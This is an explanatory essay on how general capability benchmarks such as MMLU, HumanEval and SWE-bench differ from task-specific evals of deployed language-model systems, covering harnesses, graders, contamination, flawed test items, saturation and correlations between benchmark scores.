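# Why task-specific evals differ from general capability benchmarks for deployed language-model systems

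## Models, systems, benchmarks and evals

A general capability benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers share so that they can compare language models. A task-specific eval (short for evaluation) is a test of one AI system on the work that system does. Both usually produce a percentage. How well a benchmark percentage predicts the performance of a product built on the model depends on what the product adds to the model. The vocabulary for discussing these additions is new and rather loose. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary for newcomers who find these terms confusing.

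### From a model to a system

A language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again until the output is complete. Since the pick usually involves chance, the same input can produce different outputs.

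Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle refund requests. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. If the shop passes her message to a bare model, the model will write a polite, plausible reply. But its input contains neither the shop's returns policy nor the customer's order, so any deadline or amount in the reply is a guess. The model also only produces text, so writing that a refund is on its way doesn't issue one.

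The cheapest way to improve the system is with a prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shop's software adds before every customer message. The prompt might set the tone, forbid refunds above $100 without a human's approval, and require a handover to staff when a customer disputes a charge. It changes the output without changing the network.

Tools connect the model's text to the shop's accounts. A tool is an ordinary program that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. Software outside the model reads the request, runs the program and adds the result to the model's next input. The refund assistant needs tools to verify a customer's identity, look up an order, issue a refund and send a confirmation.

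Retrieval means looking up documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The shop's returns policy has exceptions for sale items, perishables and faulty goods, and staff revise it often, so a search step finds the passages about cracked kettles and adds them to the input. This adds a new way to fail, because if the search returns last year's policy, the customer gets the wrong answer even if the model applies that policy correctly.

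The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that connects these parts. It supplies instructions and tools, manages the conversation and determines when to stop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formalises the harness as three procedures: one selects what goes into the model's input at each step, one carries out the actions requested in the output and updates the record of the current state, and one checks whether to end the run. In the kettle example, the harness first assembles the prompt, the tool descriptions, the policy passages and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, which then outputs a request to refund $40. The harness carries out the refund and continues the loop until the model produces a closing reply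 or the run reaches a step limit.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the tack that ties a draught horse to a cart and directs the horse's power. His definition also requires at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. For example, if the $100 limit appears only in the prompt, the model may still issue a larger refund, but a check in the harness would block it.

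The system is the model together with its prompt, tools, retrieval and surrounding software, as the customer uses it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable way to separate the two. The model is the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The prompt, the document store and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, belong to the system. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, too, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A shop that rewrites its prompt therefore has the same model but a different system. In commercial usage, however, Sun and colleagues note that providers often sell a network bundled with filters and a prompt and call the whole package a model.

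### What every test contains

A test of a model on its own and a test of a complete assistant that handles refunds have the same basic parts. The definitions below follow Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from January 2026.

A task is a single test case with defined inputs and a defined standard of success. One of the shop's tasks might be the cracked kettle, which cost $40 and was delivered twelve days ago. The right result is a $40 refund and a closed ticket. Each run of a task is an attempt (Anthropic calls it a "trial"), and evaluators make several because outputs vary. A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an attempt passes. An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader.

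One task can have several graders. Anthropic gives the example of a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the refund went through, that the ticket is resolved, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. An LLM judge assesses whether the replies showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the retrieved policy. Another rule limits the conversation to ten turns.

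The score summarises the grades, most simply as the share of attempts that pass. If 100 tasks with three attempts each yield 270 passes, the score is 90%. This score weights every task equally, whether the request it represents arrives hourly or twice a year.

Anthropic also separates the transcript (the complete record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of things when the attempt ends). A transcript can end with a message confirming the refund while the shop's database contains no refund. A grader that checks only the message passes that attempt, so catching the failure requires querying the database.

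An agent here is a model that a harness runs in a loop with tools. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. *MedicalHarness* writes an agent as a pair (m, h), model and harness, and scores the sequence of steps that the pair produces. When the kettle refund fails, the fault may lie in the model, the harness, or how they fit together, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. For the same reason, if a test involved tools and several steps, "model X scores 80%" is incomplete without the name of the harness.

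Benchmarks and task-specific evals differ in where their tasks and scoring rules come from. A benchmark such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) or HumanEval (short programming problems) uses the same tasks and scoring rule for everyone, so people can compare two models' scores on it. A task-specific eval takes its tasks from one system's job and grades them by that job's standard, so its score may mean little to anyone running a different system. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the "frontier evals" its researchers use to measure models across domains and the "contextual evals" that fit a single product or workflow.

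Others define these terms differently. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for any set of tasks. It notes that others would call that a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity.

### Capability and task performance

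Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from the model's answers to particular questions, much as psychologists infer a trait from answers to an intelligence test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) develops this parallel in detail. Evaluators also try different prompts and settings, a process known as elicitation. The International Network warns that without elicitation, a test can miss abilities that a model has but does not display by default.

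Task performance is how often a given system, as configured, succeeds at its job, and at what cost. Here "its job" means the task distribution, which is the set of inputs the system receives and how often each kind occurs. For the shop, that might be mostly routine returns inside the permitted period, a fair number of damaged goods, some parcels that never arrived, and an occasional attempt at fraud. A system can be excellent on lost parcels and still perform badly overall if few customers ask about them.

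A system's task performance can be better or worse than its model's capability suggests. Refunds still go wrong when a very capable model runs inside a poor system. The search step may return an outdated policy, the harness may cut out the order number when it trims a long conversation to save money, or the refund program may time out without a retry. A test of the model alone would detect none of these failures.

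A weaker model may still be good enough. Most refund requests call for reading a short message and applying a short rule, and skill at graduate-level physics doesn't help with that. Tools can also handle the parts that a weak model does badly. If the model often miscounts the days since delivery, the shop can have an ordinary program count them and return "eligible" or "not eligible", so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Axios reported in *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) that executives increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do the job.

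Cost belongs in the definition because it can change which system is better. In an invented example, a strong model costs 10 cents per request and succeeds 96% of the time, a weak one costs 1 cent and succeeds 94% of the time, and each failure takes $4 of staff time to fix. The strong model then costs 10 cents plus 4% of $4, or 26 cents per request, and the weak one costs 1 cent plus 6% of $4, or 25 cents. The weak model is cheaper overall, but a ranking by capability alone would leave out this comparison. Its 1-cent advantage would vanish if some failures were refunds wrongly paid, which cost more than staff time.

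### From a benchmark score to a prediction about a system

Now suppose the shop's owner reads that a model scores 90% on a well-known benchmark and concludes that an assistant built on it will handle the shop's requests. Set out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The benchmark tested the same thing that the shop will deploy.
2. The benchmark's questions are like the customers' requests, both in kind and in how often each kind turns up.
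3. Success on the benchmark means what success means to the shop.
4. The benchmark ran under conditions like those in which customers will use the assistant.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a measurement supports a further conclusion only in combination with added assumptions, and that bolder conclusions need stronger assumptions. A 90% benchmark score most easily supports a claim about how the model would do on more questions of the same sort. Even for that claim, the test items must be independent of the model (its developers did not train it on them), they must be a fair random sample of the questions at issue, and there must be enough of them. Concluding that the model will work well as a refund assistant requires much stronger assumptions.

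The benchmark tested a different system from the one the shop will deploy. The evaluators measured the 90% score on the model with their own instructions added to the questions. The shop will deploy that model with a policy search, several tools and a harness, any of which could raise or lower its success rate.

Benchmark inputs may also differ from those a deployed system receives. Exam questions tend to be self-contained, whereas customers forget their order numbers, put two complaints in one message, and attach photographs of the wrong box. Even when a benchmark includes the same kinds of input as the deployed system receives, the proportion of each kind matters.

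A benchmark may count a response as successful if it gives the correct multiple-choice letter or a program that passes its tests. A shop that uses a language model to handle refunds wants the right amount to reach the right person, in line with policy, and the customer to understand what happened. Refusing a valid claim loses a customer, while paying an invalid one loses money, and a score of 90% doesn't show how many of the errors were of each kind.

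Conditions of use include how long the customer will wait, whether the assistant gets one try or several, and whether people argue with it or try to trick it. The International Network advises evaluators to approximate real prompt formats, interaction styles and task complexity when they want to know how useful a model will be in a customer-facing application.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes a similar list. He describes each study by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period, and compares the benchmark with the deployment field by field. He lists the period separately because a model update or a new returns policy can make an earlier result obsolete, though conditions of use cover such changes well enough. Reynolds also adopts the measurement theorist Michael Kane's principle that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make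 up for weakness in another. Even if the benchmark's questions closely resemble the shop's requests, the deployed system can still fail because its refund tool is broken.

The owner's conclusion could still be true, but a mismatch leaves it unsupported until someone shows that the difference is harmless, as some differences are. A more modest conclusion needs less support. For example, an owner choosing between two models needs only their ranking to carry over to refunds, not the 90% figure.

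The shop can avoid this chain by running the assistant on a sample of its own requests and grading the results by its own standard. Reynolds calls this replacement, and it is a task-specific eval. How well it secures the four premises depends on how well it is built, since simulated customers may be more patient than real ones and last month's requests may not resemble next month's. It also takes time and expertise that using a published benchmark score does not. So it matters how often the premises behind the easier inference from a benchmark score hold, and by how much they fail when they do not. The following sections test each premise.

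## What a score on MMLU or HumanEval measures

Whether a 90% benchmark score has any bearing on refunds depends on what the 90% counts. MMLU and HumanEval are good tests to examine because both are simple and model developers reported scores on them for years.

### One MMLU question, from prompt to score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU to measure what models had learned from their training text. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test set has 14,079 four-option multiple-choice questions, with at least 100 per subject.

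In one high school mathematics question with invented units, four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. Since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps, the correct answer is C.

For MMLU, evaluators begin the prompt with a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics." They then add up to five solved examples from the same subject, the question itself, and the word "Answer:". Researchers call this few-shot prompting. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them.

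Hendrycks and colleagues determined MMLU answers differently for GPT-3 and UnifiedQA. For GPT-3, they compared the probabilities of four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the highest. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.22, gives each of the other three letters less, and spreads more than half of its probability over tokens that are not letters. The evaluators still record C, and the model gets the point if C is correct, although it would probably have written something else if it had generated text freely. UnifiedQA wrote out a reply, and the evaluators chose the option that shared the most tokens with it. Neither method tests whether the model can write an answer that a person could use.

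The final MMLU score is the share of all test questions answered correctly, so subjects with more questions count for more. This average can hide large differences between subjects. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would give. Guessing also inflates the total. A model that reliably answers a share q of the questions correctly and guesses the rest scores q + (1 − q)/4, so GPT-3's 43.9% would correspond to a q of only about 25%. Online workers without specialist training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

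### One HumanEval problem, and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The researchers wrote its 164 problems by hand because the public code in the training data already included solutions to many published problems.

Each HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should pick out 5 and 7 and return 12. The model writes the rest of the function. Software runs it in an isolated environment against unit tests, which are small programs that call the function with chosen inputs and check the results. A problem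 has 7.7 tests on average, and an attempt must pass all of them. Because the grader runs the code, a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like the reference program.

To allow for varying outputs, Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To measure it, they generated n = 200 programs per problem and counted the number c that passed, because generating only k programs and checking whether any passes gives a noisy result.

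Now imagine drawing k of those n programs at random. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(n, k) possible draws. A draw contains no success only if all k programs come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n−c, k) ways. The share of draws with at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, suppose two of five programs pass and k is 2. There are 10 possible pairs of programs, and 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The benchmark score is the average of these values over all 164 problems.

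Estimating pass@k from the observed success rate, c/n, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a result that is too low on average. In the same example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Suppose instead that a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator generates two programs. Neither program passes a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The proper formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 75%. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100%, for a weighted average of 62.5%.

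The score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues show one problem that a single attempt solves with a probability of 0.005. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. But someone who uses the model to complete code as they type wants one suggestion and has no unit tests for picking the best of 100. A further-trained version of Codex scored 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt with the highest average token probability.

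Both benchmarks are now largely too easy for the best models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models match or exceed the human baseline on MMLU. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites HumanEval as a test on which the top systems get nearly identical scores. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU from 2024, has ten options per question, which reduces the expected score from guessing to 10%. By early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91.2% on it.

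### From a score to a capability

How well a score supports a claim about a capability, such as medical knowledge, depends on the test's construct validity, which is the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the inference from score to ability into parts. A benchmark starts from a phenomenon, represents it with a task, scores the task with a metric, and supports a claim about the phenomenon. A flaw in any of these parts can undermine the claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number.

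MMLU is meant to measure academic and professional understanding, but a model can pick the right letter without much of it. The model may rule out three implausible options or have seen the question before. Hendrycks and colleagues found a related example outside the multiple-choice format. GPT-3 correctly spelled out the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A question about the acronym would have given the model credit for a rule it did not apply.

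Bean and colleagues reviewed papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to see how often benchmark builders deal with such problems. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189. A language model then screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, from which 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

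About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence for their benchmark's construct validity.

These percentages describe how researchers build and report benchmarks. They don't show how wrong any particular score is. Classifying the papers involved judgement, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

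A benchmark's validity also depends on what people claim its scores show. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they have more doubts when people read its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

### Wrong questions and faulty graders

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In the virology sample, 57% did. Some answer keys were wrong, and some questions had two right options or none. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. If a model answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones, it would score about 95%. Small differences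 between high MMLU scores may therefore have little to do with knowledge.

Gema and colleagues also found that removing faulty questions changes rankings. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to first. But only 43 sound questions remained in that sample, and one question separates first place (93%) from fifth (91%). The jump is evidence both of bad answer keys and of how easily a ranking on a single subject can change.

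GSM8K is a more extreme case. About 5% of its questions are invalid, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top after revision. The paper also proposes a way to find such questions without having experts check every one. Models that do well overall should usually beat weaker models on a sound question. If the reverse happens, the question may be flawed, and an expert should check it.

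This method's results are easy to misread. Experts confirmed that 21 of the 50 most suspicious questions on GSM8K (42%) were faulty, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index* gives 42% as the rate of invalid questions on the whole benchmark.

Mistakes also spread when benchmark builders reuse old material. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found reasoning errors from GSM8K and answer-key faults from MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks. Still, bad questions do not account for every failure on an old test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen supposedly solved benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible, and found that models still made genuine mistakes. These mistakes matter to a shop because most of its requests are easy.

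The flaws in coding benchmarks are often in the unit tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

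The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full benchmark, since OpenAI did not audit the rest. Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that only 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

### Training on the test

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Gema and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this in MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. A model is more likely to match a wrong answer key by memorising it than by reasoning.

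OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified more directly. It used GPT-5 to send varied prompts about each task to three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in at least some cases.

Contamination can also hide the faults in a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description left out. The model had memorized the parameter, and its written reasoning mentioned it and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

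OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. This possible motive is a fair reason for caution, although OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model.

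The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not last long either. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks, which cover several programming languages, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

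Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were misleading or incomplete, which lowers scores. Others had tests that covered too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The pass rate alone does not show whether it guessed correctly, remembered the answers, or wrote incomplete repairs that the tests failed to catch.

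### Scores near the ceiling and lucky winners

Even a benchmark with sound questions stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score about the same. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and the best score is close to the highest that seems attainable. They examined 60 benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

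That count depends on a cautious choice in how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the first and fifth models would vary by chance. They divide the gap by this error, but compute the error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test with 10,000 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the two-point gap is clear. Using √n raises the error to 4.4 points, and the test counts as highly saturated. Some of the 29 may therefore still separate models better than the label suggests.

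Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help prevent saturation, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is not always a fault, because it may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. If every leading model can write short Python functions, they should all score highly on HumanEval.

When models are close in ability, the highest score also tends to be too high. Suppose ten models would each pass 75% of an endless supply of tasks. On any 500 of those tasks, chance typically moves a score by about two points. If these errors were independent across models, the highest of the ten scores would be about three points too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Real models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

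Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much chance inflates the winning score on SWE-bench Verified, using 173 leaderboard entries. They drew many random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries again on each sample, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The data could not put the 13 entries in the top group in order.

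The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, which is less than the 0.9-point error. A private test has the same problem, because the error comes from the limited number of tasks, not from leaks.

### What benchmarks do well

DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted shared tests in the late 1980s after struggling for years to tell whether the AI research it funded was making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, researchers received public data for a well-defined problem, and their programs were then scored on unseen examples. DARPA could then compare scores instead of relying on grand promises.

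The main appeal of these benchmarks is still that they test models under common conditions. When two models answer the same questions under the same rules, neither developer can gain by choosing easier questions. Keeping conditions the same takes some discipline, because developers often use their own prompts and settings when they report scores. The Center for AI Safety says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it tests all models with a uniform setup for this reason.

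Benchmarks are also easy to use once the questions exist. Grading MMLU means comparing letters with an answer key, and grading HumanEval means running short programs. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and check a developer's claim. OpenAI calls it "resource-intensive" to have experts write private tasks and grade the answers instead.

Because the questions stay fixed, scores from different years can be compared. The rise from GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 to today's human-level scores reflects a real change, even if contamination accounts for part of it. The move from HumanEval's short functions to repairs in large codebases also reflects a real change. For the shop, a benchmark is a sensible first filter. If a model does no better than chance on MMLU, the shop has little reason to build a detailed refund eval to find out whether the model can apply a returns policy.

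### What a perfect benchmark would still leave out

Better benchmarks can fix most of these faults. Experts can correct the answer keys, and benchmark developers can write new tasks and keep them out of training data. Harder questions leave room for scores to rise. Adding questions reduces the winner's curse, but slowly. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Leaderboards can also group models whose scores are too close to rank.

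However, some repairs make a test less like real work. Brand and Denain note that experts kept only tasks with clear descriptions and well-defined solutions when they built SWE-bench Verified. About 90% of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Removing ambiguous questions improves an exam, but a system that answers a shop's customers still has to handle their ambiguous messages.

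Even a perfect MMLU, with no errors, no leaks and an unlimited supply of questions, would measure only the share of such questions that a model gets right under those test conditions. The shop would still need all four premises to draw a conclusion about its refund assistant from that score. A perfect HumanEval would measure only how well a model writes a function after somebody else has decided what the function should do.

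The score from a perfect test could still help predict how well the assistant works, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But someone has to compare benchmark scores with results on other work to know how well the scores predict those results.

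## How well general benchmark scores predict other scores

The best argument for general benchmarks is that a model that does well on one usually does well on others. If this pattern extends to work that no benchmark covers, a shop owner can learn something about how well a model will handle refunds from its score on a graduate-level physics test. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict results outside the test.

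### How closely benchmarks agree

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate the most common version, Spearman's ρ, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. For n models without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

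Suppose five models finish 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a maths test, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a coding test. Four models move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 0.8.

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation (ρ) for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A test from another field is therefore almost as good a guide to a model's rank as a second test from the same field. Epoch's notes on method reverse the two category medians and give the number of benchmarks as 15, but only the order used here fits Epoch's statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them. The correlation for a single pair is less reliable than the median, because some pairs share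 as few as five models. Two random orders of five models have a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The pattern also appears in tests that look more like office work. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark for workplace assistants, has rank correlations above 0.9 with two academic exams, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, is only 0.74.

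*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) sorted real chatbot requests into 143 work activities from a US government list and tested ten models on each. There was a clear leader in 37 activities, and in 35 of them it was gpt-oss-120b. The grading may explain part of this consistency, since LLM judges scored all the activities and a judge may favor one model's style in every activity. In a further test on 40 activities, the models differed most on giving technical guidance and least on jobs such as maintaining records. If handling refunds is more like record-keeping than technical guidance, the choice of model may not matter much to the shop.

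### From many scores to one scale

Researchers use factor analysis to see whether a few hidden variables, called factors, could produce all these correlations. Suppose every model had one general ability, and each benchmark score combined that ability with something specific to that benchmark. If one benchmark correlates 0.9 with the ability and another 0.8, they should correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. The 0.9 and 0.8 are the benchmarks' loadings on the factor. Factor analysis uses the correlations to estimate the loadings and the proportion of the benchmarks' shared variation that each factor accounts for.

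Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis, but it does not first separate out the variation specific to each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then repeats this for the variation that remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation, and its largest weights are positive and similar in size. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

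The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this finding into a scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits them all together so that an S-shaped curve predicts the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch scaled its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 130 would score about 5% and a model at 150 about 73%. The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests they did take. Its median rank correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, partly because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Epoch warns that a specialised model can get a low value even if it is very good in its field, and that developers who optimise for popular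 benchmarks can push their models' values too high.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) make the strongest case for predicting one score from others. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To predict the rest, their method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights, and combines them into a score. Using two numbers per model predicted hidden scores better than using one or three. With results from only five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error on a model's other scores was 3.93 percentage points, or the equivalent for benchmarks not scored in percentages.

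They chose those five benchmarks using the same data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A stricter test used 27 newly released models and only data from before each release. Given five scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points. That is impressive for scores that come from many companies with different prompts and harnesses, but it is about as large as the differences that matter to a buyer, since the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro were within 4.2 points of each other in early 2026. The method preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings between models, but only with a five-point margin allowed on the true scores.

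A more basic obstacle for the shop is that neither method can predict a model's score on a benchmark without other models' scores on it. Epoch has to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. Nobody has published scores on this shop's refund requests. The owner would have to run several models on her requests before either method could forecast the next model's result, and she would then already have a task-specific eval.

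### Size, release date and what is left over

A general factor doesn't have to be a single skill. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Language models have likewise grown larger and improved in many ways at once.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the general factor comes from model size, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variation, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the agreement between tasks, but far from all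 of it.

Kearns then built size into the factor model. The dominant factor split into three main ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning that requires some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of many steps. To check whether these factors predict better, he hid one task at a time, fitted each method on the weaker 80% of models, and forecast the scores of the strongest 20%. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56.

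*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release dates instead of model size, because developers now rarely publish the size of their best models. Its data come from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where a single operator runs every test with the same harness, which removes one source of noise. The snapshot covers twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

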